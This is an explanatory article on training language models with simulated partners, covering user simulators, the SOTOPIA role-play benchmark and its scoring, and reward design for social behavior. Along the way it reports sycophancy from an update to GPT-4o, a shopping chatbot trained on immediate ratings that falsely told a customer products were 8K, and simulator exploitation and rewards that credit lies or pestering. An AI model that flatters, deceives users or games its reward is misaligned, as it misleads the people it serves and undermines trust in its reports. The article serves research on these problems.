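# Simulated users and social environments for training relational behavior in language models

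## What is a simulated partner, and why train a language model with one?

A simulated partner is a language model that plays the other person in a conversation. It may play a customer who received the wrong order, a patient, a pupil or a friend. Developers use simulated partners to train and test other language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model being trained talks with the partner, often many thousands of times, and developers adjust it according to how the conversations turn out. They want the model to behave better toward people, and their success depends a good deal on how closely the simulated partner resembles a person.

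### Conduct that depends on a relationship

Suppose someone shows a draft essay to another person, who says that the argument collapses halfway through and the second half should be cut. Saying this is part of a tutor's job, and keeping quiet would fail the pupil. A friend may say the same thing, though most writers would expect some sign that the friend cares how they take it. The remark would be out of place from a customer-service agent whom the writer had contacted about a printing order, even if it were accurate. Now suppose the writer had said a few minutes earlier that they felt discouraged and close to giving up. The tutor still owes the pupil the truth about the essay, but has to consider how much of it to deliver today. The friend should probably ask about the discouragement before discussing the essay. Little changes for the agent beyond ordinary courtesy.

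The criticism is worded identically each time, but the relational norm differs. A relational norm is a standard of conduct that depends on the relationship between the parties and its history. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such norms through four "cooperative functions" that a relationship may serve. Care means helping in response to need, with no particular return expected. Transaction means exchange in which both sides track what they give and get. Hierarchy means coordination between people with unequal authority, and mating means finding and keeping sexual partners. Each type of relationship has its own mix of expectations about these functions, and each expectation can be strong, weak or negative. People expect friends to care for each other and to avoid keeping accounts. They expect a boss and an employee to transact under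 unequal authority, and they object to sexual remarks between them that a couple might welcome from each other.

The same paper gives the example of a chatbot that tells a lonely and depressed user it cannot discuss their personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. That reply looks like a malfunction in a mental-health screening app, but like a sensible boundary when it comes from a math tutor or a financial adviser.

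In earlier work with a US sample, Earp's group found that these expectations predicted people's moral judgments across relationships better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. That evidence concerns relationships between people, and how far the norms carry over to chatbots is a separate empirical question. The framework also describes only what people in a given society expect, not whether they are right to expect it, so a developer who wants a model to follow relational norms still has to choose which ones.

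### What a rating of one reply leaves out

Developers have commonly tuned assistants with ratings of single replies. A person, or a model standing in for one, rates one reply or compares two, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the essay case, a rater can tell whether the criticism is accurate and well put, and may notice the remark about discouragement if it appears in the text shown, but will probably miss one made in last week's conversation. The rater also scores the reply before the writer has had a chance to revise the essay, argue back or give up.

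In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company had been shaping the model partly with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" because it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

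*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far customer ratings diverge from outcomes in simulated shopping advice. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. The outcome score was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase failed the customer's requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction climbed steadily while the outcome score fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did. When the chatbot was trained on hindsight ratings, given after the rater saw a simulated result of the purchase, satisfaction and outcomes rose together. A language model played both the customer and the rater,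 so the training curves show how the mechanism works but are weak evidence of how often real shoppers would be misled. An online study with human participants also favored the chatbot trained with hindsight.

Even an honest reply can be hard to evaluate by itself. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants help with an article. A model rewarded one reply at a time may write a decent introduction and a decent conclusion that do not fit together. It would do better to ask whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's tone, but that question does little good until the user answers it.

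### How training with a simulated partner works

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A model takes an action, which in conversation means giving a reply, and sooner or later receives a numerical reward. Training makes actions that lead to higher rewards more likely, and then the model tries again. Nobody has to supply the correct reply. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of booking flights by telephone. The designer sets a small penalty for every turn the system takes and a large reward for a completed booking, and the system learns from these what to ask and when.

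What the system tries to maximize is the total reward over the conversation:

R = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ is the reward after the action following that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives earlier rewards more weight. A clarifying question may lower r₁ slightly and still be the best action, because it makes higher rewards possible later.

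In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) set up this procedure for language models in general-purpose chat. They used a user simulator, a simulated partner that plays the user of an AI assistant.

1. The user simulator receives a goal, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely, and writes an opening message.
2. The trained model, the one whose behavior the developers want to improve, sees the message but not the goal, and replies.
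3. The user simulator reacts. It may answer a question, ask for a change or end the conversation.
4. The two continue until the simulator stops or they reach five exchanges. That limit would cover 91% of the conversations in WildChat, the collection of real chats from which the researchers drew the goals.
5. Two judges, language models that score the conversation, read all of it together with the hidden goal. Each gives a mark from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward.

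An episode is one complete simulated conversation. After a batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the model being trained, and the process repeats.

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever responds to the learner's actions. For a walking robot, it is the floor and the laws of physics. In conversation, as Suh and colleagues point out, it is the other party, whose reaction to the conversation so far, including the model's latest reply, determines the situation the model faces next. So the model practices only in situations the partner produces. If a simulated friend forgives every tactless remark, the model never has to deal with a friend who has taken offense, and it gets no reward for tact unless the judge happens to give one.

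Wu and colleagues use the partner in another way. Their method scores each reply separately, but first plays the conversation forward with a simulated user to see where the reply leads. Writing h for the conversation so far, m for the reply, g for the user's goal and f for a simulated continuation, the score is

MR(m | h, g) = E[R*(h, m, f | g)],

the average result over possible continuations. The result R* combines success at the task with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. In their document-editing task, looking further ahead, from one turn up to three, generally gave better results.

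### Conversing and evaluating

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two jobs a simulated partner can have, generating the user's turns and evaluating the model's performance. Some set-ups use one model for both, as in the shopping study, where the same language model played the customer and gave the ratings. Suh and colleagues use separate judges for scoring. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a simulated customer talks to the agent, and a fixed rule then checks whether the airline's or shop's database is in the right state.

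The two jobs can go wrong independently. A simulated friend might react believably to the harsh verdict on the essay, by going quiet, while a judge whose scoring guide covers only accuracy gives the critic full marks. Or the judge might apply sound standards to a conversation no real friend would have had. Better judging does not fix an unrealistic conversation, because the trained model has still practiced on the wrong situations.

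### Why not train with people?

The simplest reason to train with a simulated partner is that it can supply more conversations than a collection of real dialogues. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues used a flight-booking system that had to collect only four details: two cities, a date and a time. Even this system had 20,736 combinations of conversation state and system action, before they ruled some out as senseless. They ran 100,000 training cycles with each simulated user, while their collection of real dialogues held only 697.

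Recorded conversations are easy to reuse, but they don't include reactions to new replies. A simulated partner can respond to whatever the model says, so the model can try approaches that appear nowhere in the records. Researchers can also repeat an experiment with one thing changed. Suh and colleagues kept the judges, scoring guide and initial assistant the same and varied only the user simulator, which would be hard to do with a changing group of volunteers. Using real people also takes many participants. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 to cover the 165 tasks of τ-bench, just for testing.

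The other reason to use simulated partners is to protect people while the model learns from its mistakes. It makes many early in training, and few people would want a half-trained tutor or counselor to make them with real pupils or patients.

A model trained with simulated partners may learn how the simulator behaves instead of how people do. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Jiang (2025) distinguishes two uses of simulators. A rough simulator is enough to check that a training procedure runs properly before trying it on the real system. But if the model learns its final behavior in the simulator, the simulator must closely resemble the real system, and Jiang lists human psychology among the things that may not be feasible to simulate accurately. Training an assistant with simulated partners falls under the second use, so it needs this close resemblance.

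Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, illustrate the failure with a hypothetical example from teaching. A language model told to act as a beginner in linear algebra understands any explanation at once, and may correct the tutor's mistakes. A tutor model that practices with this simulated student would be rewarded for good and bad explanations alike, so the reward would not teach it to explain well. The sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics, is the difference between simulated partners and real people, or between results obtained with each. Simulator exploitation happens when a model gains reward through quirks of the partner or the judge without treating people any better.

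### Simulated users before language models

In the late 1990s, researchers working on spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone booking lines, began building statistical user simulators. Most of these simulators worked with intentions rather than sentences. They represented "I want to go to London," for example, as a record that the user had given London as the destination.

According to the survey by Schatzmann and colleagues, Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first statistical model for simulating users in 1997. It used recorded dialogues to estimate how likely each user action was after each system action, without taking anything earlier into account. The simulated user could therefore ask to fly from New York and, a turn later, to New York. Levin and colleagues then restricted the model to sensible pairs of question and answer. Scheffler and Young gave the user a fixed goal and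 mapped out the possible paths of a conversation in advance, which required a lot of manual work for every new subject. Pietquin added a simple memory of what the user had already said.

By 2005 the standard practice was to train a booking system on one of these simulators and then test it on the same one. Schatzmann and colleagues tested whether the results carried over to other simulators. They scored dialogues by how many of the four details the system obtained and confirmed, minus one point for each system turn. A system trained on the simple 1997 model scored 129.9 with that model, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-designed system, but it scored only 62.9 with Pietquin's more elaborate simulated user. Systems trained on the better simulators also did well with the simple one, but they all learned to open the call by asking for all four details at once. None of the simulated users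 refused to go along with this. Real callers probably would, but the experiment didn't include any.

Later designs gave the simulated user an agenda, based on its goal and updated during the conversation. Neural networks then learned user behavior directly from data, though *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that they needed a lot of it and were harder to interpret. The dominant approach now, according to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), is to take a language model tuned to follow instructions and tell it whom to play. The instruction typically states what the person wants and how they behave. In the simplest version they tested, Suh and colleagues told the model that it was a human user and should avoid giving too much detail.

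A partner made this way doesn't need a list of permitted actions, and it can play a patient or a friend as easily as someone booking a flight. Researchers have used such partners in customer service, software engineering and clinical diagnosis, and in social environments such as SOTOPIA, where characters with their own goals negotiate, argue or ask each other for favors. But most of these partners are built from models first trained as assistants, and they tend to stay agreeable even when the person they are playing would not.

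## How does SOTOPIA test social behavior?

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a role-playing environment for language models. Two characters with private goals meet in an everyday scene and interact until one of them leaves or they reach the turn limit. A judge then scores how each character did. Language models usually play both parts, so each is the other's simulated partner, but people can play too. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues built it because many earlier tests of social understanding were fixed sets of questions with no interaction. Researchers have since begun to train models in it.

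The scenes are in English text, and the characters are friends, relatives, partners, acquaintances or strangers. None of them is an AI assistant talking to a user.

### Setting up an episode

An episode needs a scenario, two characters and a goal for each. The researchers had GPT-4 draft 90 scenarios. Sixty were based on short situations in existing datasets on social norms, everyday reasoning and negotiation. The other 30 came from templates for two tasks, haggling over second-hand goods and finding out whether two strangers have a friend in common. The researchers checked and edited the drafts by hand and threw out 10% of them.

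SOTOPIA also has 40 characters aged 21 to 63. Each has an occupation, personality traits, values, a decision-making style, one publicly known fact and one secret. The relationship between two characters determines which scenes they can play and how much of each other's profile they see. Relatives, friends and romantic partners see everything except the secret. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public fact, and strangers see nothing. Neither character sees the other's goal, whatever their relationship.

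These details can change which approach works. For example, one task is to get a romantic partner to stop texting during a video call. An appeal to good manners may work if the partner values conformity, while a caring partner may respond better to hearing that the texting hurts. SOTOPIA has five pairs of characters for each scenario, for a total of 450 tasks.

The characters take turns. On each turn, the model receives the scenario, its own character and goal, and everything that has happened so far. It can speak, make a gesture such as a smile or a hug, take a physical action such as playing music, do nothing, or leave. The episode ends when one character leaves or after 20 turns.

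In one published episode, Zane, a graphic designer, is selling unused Samsung phones for $650 each. Giselle, an art student played by a human participant, wants one. Giselle's private target price is $454 and Zane's is $610. Under their instructions, each receives a bonus for beating the target and a penalty for missing it by a lot.

Zane offers a discount for bulk purchases, but Giselle wants only one phone. She points out that a shop would charge about the same and include a warranty. Zane comes down to $620 and says this is slightly above his target, which reveals roughly what price he would accept. Giselle then offers $400, arguing that the phone may not be new and that buying from a stranger is risky.

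The paper gives no scores for this episode, but its instructions for judges show how it would be scored. Giselle's goal score would depend mainly on whether the final price was below $454. Zane's remark about his target could lower his secrecy score, because that score covers private intentions as well as the secret in his profile.

### The seven scores

The judge reads the whole episode and gives each character seven whole-number scores, with reasons.

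| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved the private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behavior was natural and fitted the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character learned something new and important |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether the character gave away private facts or intentions |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the character broke a law or a social norm |
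| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship, or the character's reputation, got better or worse |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the character gained or lost, now or in the longer term |

Secrets and social rules have no positive scores because the researchers treated discretion and lawful, polite conduct as a baseline. Their guide for human raters gives examples of other scores. A relationship score of 5 is for something like strangers becoming best friends, and −5 means the two will never speak again. A free pizza is worth one point of material benefit, and a serious crime scores −10 on social rules.

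The overall score is the plain average of the seven scores and can range from about −4.3 to about 5.7.

Suppose Ana wants to borrow her friend Ben's car for the weekend, and Ben needs it himself. Ana lists every favor she has ever done him and keeps on until he hands over the keys, hurt and angry. A judge might give her 10 for the goal, 9 for believability, 3 for knowledge, 0 for secrets, −1 for social rules, −4 for the relationship and 3 for material benefit:

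(10 + 9 + 3 + 0 − 1 − 4 + 3) / 7 = 20/7 ≈ 2.86

Suppose Ana instead accepts Ben's refusal and takes his offer of a lift on Saturday. Her goal score might be 4, her relationship score 2 and her material benefit 1, with nothing lost on social rules. Her total falls to 19 and her average to 2.71. Pestering Ben scores higher because the six extra points for getting the car cancel the six-point difference in relationship score, and the material benefit outweighs the penalty for rudeness. A developer who used this average as a reward would therefore train the model to pester him.

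### What the first experiments found

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues paired four models with one another on all 450 tasks and used GPT-4 as the judge. Average goal completion scores across partners were 7.62 for GPT-4, 6.45 for GPT-3.5, 5.38 for Llama-2-70b-chat and 4.10 for MPT-30b-chat. These models are long out of date, and training in SOTOPIA has since produced higher scores. *Sotopia-RL* reports 7.17 for goal completion on the harder tasks described below.

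The early results are still useful because they show that a model's score depends partly on its partner. When GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to find a mutual friend, Llama 2 kept ignoring GPT-4's questions, and both failed. Results from papers that use different partners may therefore not be comparable. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) deals with this by reporting two sets of results, one with the model playing against itself and one with GPT-4o as a fixed partner. With GPT-4o, it runs each task twice so that each model speaks first once.

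All four models also sometimes leaked secrets or broke norms. In one scene, a character has to persuade a fellow prisoner to confess. The model playing her opened by volunteering her own secret, that she had covered up a crime for her brother.

For a comparison with people, the researchers picked the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4 and called this subset SOTOPIA-hard. They chose the tasks with the largest gap between the best score any model could plausibly get, estimated as the average plus three standard deviations, and the worst score GPT-4 might get, estimated as its average minus three standard deviations. Recent papers use a version with 70 tasks, made up of 14 scenarios with five pairs of characters each.

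People played these tasks 20 times with each other and 40 times with GPT-4, without knowing their partner's identity. For goal completion, GPT-4 scored 4.85 when playing with people, while people scored 5.95 with GPT-4 and 6.15 with each other. Human raters judging the same episodes gave GPT-4 5.25, people playing with GPT-4 6.53, and people playing with each other 6.05. In these human ratings, only the people playing with GPT-4 scored significantly higher than it did.

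The human players were more stubborn and said less. They averaged 16.8 words a turn, compared with 45.5 for GPT-4, which tended to repeat the other character's point before answering it. As a buyer with a target of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering that amount, so any further haggling took the price above its target. In an argument over what music to play, GPT-4 proposed taking turns, while people tended to hold out for their own choice. This persistence partly explains people's higher scores. Against GPT-4, they averaged −0.60 for social rules, while GPT-4 lost no points, and the two had about the same relationship scores. The people were acting, with no real money or friendship to lose, so their results are a weak guide to how people treat actual friends.

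### How well GPT-4's scores matched human ratings

The researchers had people rate about 200 episodes using the instructions GPT-4 had received. The table gives the Pearson correlation between their scores and GPT-4's. The correlation is 1 when the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Dimension | When a model played the character | When a person played the character |
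|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Secrets | 0.22 | not available |

GPT-4 was a fairly good substitute for human raters when scoring goal completion, but a poor one when scoring secrets. It was also too lenient about secrets and social rules, often scoring above the range of the human ratings. On believability, GPT-4 gave Llama 2 an average of 8.10, while people gave it 4.28. GPT-4 still ranked the three models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, in the same overall order as people did.

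Human raters did not always agree with each other. With scores grouped into five bands, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.95 for secrets but only 0.16 for relationship. Relationship may be hard to score partly because a short scene gives little evidence of what will happen to a friendship.

These figures are for a 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer studies often use other judges. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026), for example, uses DeepSeek-v4-pro and still averages the seven scores. A newer judge may be better, but the 2023 correlations can't show that. Agreement with raters also doesn't show whether the seven dimensions capture relational norms.

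### One writer or two agents

In SOTOPIA, neither character knows what the other wants. Many researchers have generated conversations more simply, by having one model write both sides like a playwright. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) tested whether models seem more socially skilled this way in *Is this the real life?* They ran the 450 tasks with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, and used GPT-4 to score how far the characters achieved their goals.

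| Arrangement | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with private information | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Two agents able to see each other's goals and secrets | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One writer for both characters | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Graduate students who compared pairs of dialogues also found the single writer's versions more natural. The separate agents were wordy and repeated themselves.

The search for a mutual friend shows how a single writer gets such good results. Donovan and Benjamin meet at a party, each with a list of five friends, and only Jacob is on both. In the single writer's version, after brief small talk, Donovan asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob. He can't know that this is the right name, but the writer has seen both lists. On average, the shared friend's name came up 13% of the way through the conversation with a single writer and 39% of the way through with separate agents.

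In haggling, by contrast, the single writer's buyers and sellers made a deal in 94% of episodes, compared with 30% for separate agents, who tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely. Letting the agents see each other's goals did not close the gap, so knowledge alone does not explain it. The single writer also seems to favor agreeable endings. The study gives no figure for real buyers and sellers, so we can't tell which rate is more realistic.

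The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations by a single writer and tested it again in conversations between separate agents. Its goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, and raters no longer found a reliable difference in naturalness between its dialogues and the single writer's. But it now made a deal in 93% of haggling episodes, probably because it had learned to agree rather than to bargain. It barely improved at finding mutual friends. In one episode it guessed Chris and then Demetrius, as the single writer might have done, but it had not seen the other agent's list of friends. Conversations that look successful can therefore be poor training material if their writer knew things the speakers could not.

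Researchers don't always make clear which method they used. Zhou, Su and colleagues had to read the program code of *Generative Agents*, a well-known simulation of a small town, to find out which method it used. They recommend that every study report how much each agent could see.

### Forty episodes with the same person

Every SOTOPIA episode starts afresh, so characters cannot remember earlier promises or quarrels. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) linked episodes to test what happens when characters share a history. A pair of characters went through 40 scenes suited to their relationship, in random order. Some scenes were unrelated, while others were variations on earlier ones. For example, a character who may already have persuaded the other to donate to one charity asks them to donate to another.

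Goel and Zhu gave the agents one of two kinds of memory. Some received full transcripts of all earlier episodes, along with their goals in each one. Others received a 200- to 300-word summary of each episode, covering what happened, which negotiating tactics worked and what the character learned about the other character.

GPT-4 judged goal completion and believability, but it overrated believability late in the sequence. Goel and Zhu therefore added a checklist of eight faults, such as repeating sentences, taking on the other character's personality or carrying on after the goal was settled. Each fault takes five points off the believability score:

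believability = max(first score − 5 × number of faults, 0)

Two faults are enough to lower even a perfect 10 to 0, so a steep drop on this measure can come from a couple of recurring habits and doesn't necessarily mean that the portrayal of the character has failed as a whole.

With full transcripts, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all became less believable and less successful as the episodes went on. GPT-4o declined most, and its believability fell sharply over the first few episodes. The agents confused their current goals with old ones and sometimes opened a scene by talking about a previous one. Goel and Zhu interpret this as a lack of social intelligence, though some of it may reflect the general difficulty that models of that period had with very long inputs. The results with summaries support the long-input explanation, since GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 stayed close to perfect throughout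 and Llama 3.1 declined much less.

But agents could handle most of these scenes without remembering anything, so Goel and Zhu wrote five more that depended on earlier events. In one, a character at a trivia night needs an answer from a friend on the other team, whom the character has helped in the same way before. Believability held up in these scenes, but goal completion dropped sharply. The agents with summaries averaged between 6.6 and 6.9. GPT-4o averaged 5.9 with no memory, about one point lower than it did with summaries.

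Human players, each paired with a model, did well throughout, including in the five harder scenes. At the trivia night, one player reminded the friend of the earlier favor and got the answer. Another learned in episode 2 that the other character could be persuaded with pizza and an offer to take turns choosing the film, and used both in episode 32. A third remembered that a friend was busy with drawings for her design projects, offered to help with them, and got $2,000 when the friend would usually have agreed to $500.

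In these examples, the players gained by remembering information they could use. The goal score doesn't separately measure whether someone meets the obligations a shared history creates, such as keeping a promise that has become inconvenient. The other five dimensions, including relationship, changed little over the 40 episodes, and Goel and Zhu focused on the two that changed more.

### Groups and other extensions

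Several projects have changed who takes part in SOTOPIA's simulations or how well the participants can communicate. *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) is a toolkit for building custom simulations, which it scores on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions by default. *SocialVeil* (2026) tests how agents cope with barriers to communication.

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger change by moving from pairs to groups. Its 160 workplace scenarios each have three to five agents, who can write to the whole group or send private messages. Each agent knows different things and has instructions about what it may share and with whom. In one scenario, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs. The personnel officer has to help settle the plan without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave.

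The judge, GPT-5.2, checks whether each agent passed on what it should, asked the right colleague for what it lacked, got the information quickly and kept confidences. The overall score, from 0 to 1, is the geometric mean of these four results, which is the fourth root of their product. Privacy is scored so that a higher number means fewer leaks. Using a geometric mean makes it harder to offset one failure with success elsewhere. Results of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.52. Under a rule like this, getting the car would not make up so easily for the damage to Ana's friendship.

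GPT-5 did best of the six models tested, all from 2024 or 2025, scoring 0.53 with basic instructions and 0.62 with a "coach." The coach was a second call to the same model before each turn, prompting it to infer what the other agents knew, wanted and thought. Coaching also improved privacy. With Llama 4 Maverick, it cut the rate of serious violations from 24% to 7%, and the agents shared slightly more of what they were supposed to share.

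All the models were bad at asking for information. Even with help, none scored above 0.32 for asking the right colleague the right questions. In about 80% of the failures, the agent never asked at all. Conversations lasted about 18 rounds on average, but the agents exchanged most of their information in the first four and gained little from the rest. No people played these scenarios, so the models' 0.62 can't be compared with a human score.

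## How are models trained in SOTOPIA?

Researchers first trained models in SOTOPIA to imitate successful conversations, and later trained them with a reward for each utterance. A language model supplied the scores in both cases, so it matters whether people also find that the trained models improved. The human evidence in this section comes from raters who read transcripts of role-played scenes but did not talk to the models themselves.

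### Copying successful conversations

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, in two stages. The first was behavior cloning, or imitation. GPT-4 wrote 100 new social tasks, played both characters in ten episodes of each, and scored how far each character achieved its goal. The researchers kept the best episodes and trained Mistral to reproduce what the characters said. In the second stage, self-reinforcement, copies of the trained model played the tasks with each other. GPT-4 scored these episodes too, and the researchers trained the model on the best 20% for each task.

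With GPT-3.5 as the partner, Mistral's average goal score on the 90 SOTOPIA scenarios rose from 5.07 to 7.27 after imitation and to 7.62 after both stages. GPT-4 also scored 7.62. The researchers then had people rate 28 episodes per model from the hard scenarios, and compared the human goal scores with the ones GPT-4 gave the same episodes.

| Model | GPT-4's score | People's score | Difference |
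|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Imitation only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Imitation, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The full training added 2.46 points by GPT-4's scores, nearly catching up with GPT-4's own performance, but only 1.40 by people's scores, which left a gap of almost a point. With so few episodes, even the 1.40 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). People did find clear improvements in believability, relationship and social rules, so the training improved more than GPT-4's scores. But GPT-4 overrated the trained models more than the others, as the researchers warned, probably because choosing the episodes that GPT-4 rates highest favors both good play and whatever GPT-4 tends to overrate.

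The team also examined one scene in which a character wants to injure someone, running nine episodes per model. Mistral expressed an intention to go ahead in every episode, both before training and after imitation alone. After both training stages, it did so in 44% of episodes, the same rate as GPT-4. Nine episodes of a single scene can't show how the training affects safety in general.

### Why one score per episode is a weak signal

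A model trained by imitation learns only what to say, while reinforcement learning can also teach it what to avoid. But reinforcement learning needs a reward, and SOTOPIA scores an episode only after it ends.

Suppose Ana makes ten remarks while trying to borrow Ben's car, gets it, and receives a goal score of 9. Her offer to drive Ben to his football match persuaded him, while her complaint about his selfishness nearly ended the conversation. If all ten remarks receive a reward of 9, training makes both the offer and the complaint more likely. Working out how much each step contributed to a result is called the credit assignment problem.

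With enough episodes, the complaint's bad effects should show up in the averages. But in *Sotopia-RL*, by Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), a model trained by imitation got worse after reinforcement learning in which every utterance earned the full episode score. Its goal completion score on the hard scenarios fell from 6.76 to 5.61.

A goal score also leaves out some of a remark's effects. Asking Ben about his week may not help Ana get the car, but it can keep the conversation friendly and reveal when he needs to drive. Yu and colleagues therefore wanted to reward each utterance for more than its contribution to the goal.

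### Calculating a reward for one utterance

SOTOPIA-RL has four steps. It uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, both as the model that learns to converse and as the model that learns to predict rewards.

1. GPT-4o plays both characters in a set of episodes. It then reads each completed episode and rates how much each utterance mattered to the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 3. Expressed as a fraction, this rating is A. If G is the score for the whole episode, the utterance earns r = G × A.
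2. GPT-4o does this separately for goal completion, relationship and knowledge. The researchers rescale each result to between 0 and 1 and average the three.
3. A reward model learns to predict this average from the utterance and the conversation leading up to it, without seeing what came next.
4. The conversational model first learns by imitating GPT-4o's episodes. It then practices one turn at a time, with the reward model scoring its utterances.

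As an example, suppose Ana says, "I'll drive you to the match first and bring the car back with a full tank." The episode scores 9 for goal completion, 3 for relationship and 6 for knowledge. GPT-4o rates the importance of the remark as 2 out of 3 for the goal, 3 out of 3 for the relationship and 1 out of 3 for knowledge:

goal: 9 × 2/3 = 6

relationship: 3 × 3/3 = 3

knowledge: 6 × 1/3 = 2

Rescaling subtracts the lowest value for that dimension and divides by the distance between the lowest and highest. To keep the example simple, take these from SOTOPIA's own scales, which run from 0 to 10 for goal and knowledge and from −5 to 5 for relationship. The three results become 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, and the reward is

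(0.6 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.53.

Suppose Ben turns down the same offer, and the goal score is 3 instead of 9. If nothing else changes, the goal part falls to 0.2 and the reward to 0.40. The remark still gets some reward because it was considerate, but less than in a successful episode.

GPT-4o is instructed to rate how much an utterance mattered, regardless of its quality, so a lie that secures a deal can earn full credit toward the goal. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim may help a negotiator, but they use this to distinguish good utterances from good outcomes. Their reward has no separate term for honesty and omits SOTOPIA's scores for secrets and social rules.

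### Training one turn at a time

In the last step, the model learns through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method first developed for mathematical problems. At some point in a conversation, the model writes 16 alternative utterances, and the reward model scores each of them. GRPO then calculates how each score compares with the rest of the group:

advantage of utterance i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

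Training makes utterances with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For example, in a group of just four utterances with rewards of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The best utterance has an advantage of about 1.4, the worst has about −1.4, and the middle two have 0. Because the advantage compares an utterance with alternatives in the same situation, an utterance with a reward of 0.7 would have a negative advantage if the others in its group scored 0.9.

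The reward model predicts how well each of the 16 utterances would work, based on what it learned from GPT-4o's episodes. The simulated partner does not answer the utterances before the model being trained learns from them. If the characters in those episodes gave in too easily to flattery, the reward model would overrate flattery, and GRPO training would not correct the mistake.

### What contributed to the results

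Yu and colleagues tested the parts of their method on the hard scenarios, with the imitation-trained model as partner and GPT-4o as judge. They first used only the goal score and varied how they divided it among the utterances.

| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Every utterance earns the full episode score | 5.61 |
| Only the most important utterance earns it | 6.64 |
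| The utterances share it in proportion to their importance | 6.74 |
| Each utterance earns G × A | 7.21 |

Only the last method improved on imitation. Rewarding all three dimensions raised the score further, to 7.81. Rewarding relationship alone gave 7.24, about the same as rewarding the goal alone, so being pleasant seems to help agents achieve their goals in these scenes.

The three-part reward worked best with equal weights. Doubling the weight of any one dimension lowered the goal score to between 7.05 and 7.41, with the lowest score coming from doubling the goal weight. Adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered the goal score to 6.30. The results apparently depend a lot on the exact settings, or vary between training runs.

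Labeling utterances in hindsight also made a large difference. The model trained on labels given after the episode scored 7.81. When GPT-4o instead labeled each utterance without seeing the rest of the conversation, the trained model scored 6.69, slightly below imitation. Liang and colleagues similarly got better results in simulated shopping when the rater could see how the purchase turned out.

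People broadly agreed with GPT-4o's labels. Four annotators labeled the utterances in 20 episodes, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77 and with each other's at 0.72 to 0.93.

With GPT-4o as the partner, the fully trained model scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios, while GPT-4o itself scored 6.97. Yu and colleagues argue that the model must have learned more than it could have by imitating GPT-4o. But the lead is only 0.20, and other scores for the same method and partner vary by more than that. Yu and colleagues report 7.39 in their test with different partners, while Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, got 6.68 when they reran the published code.

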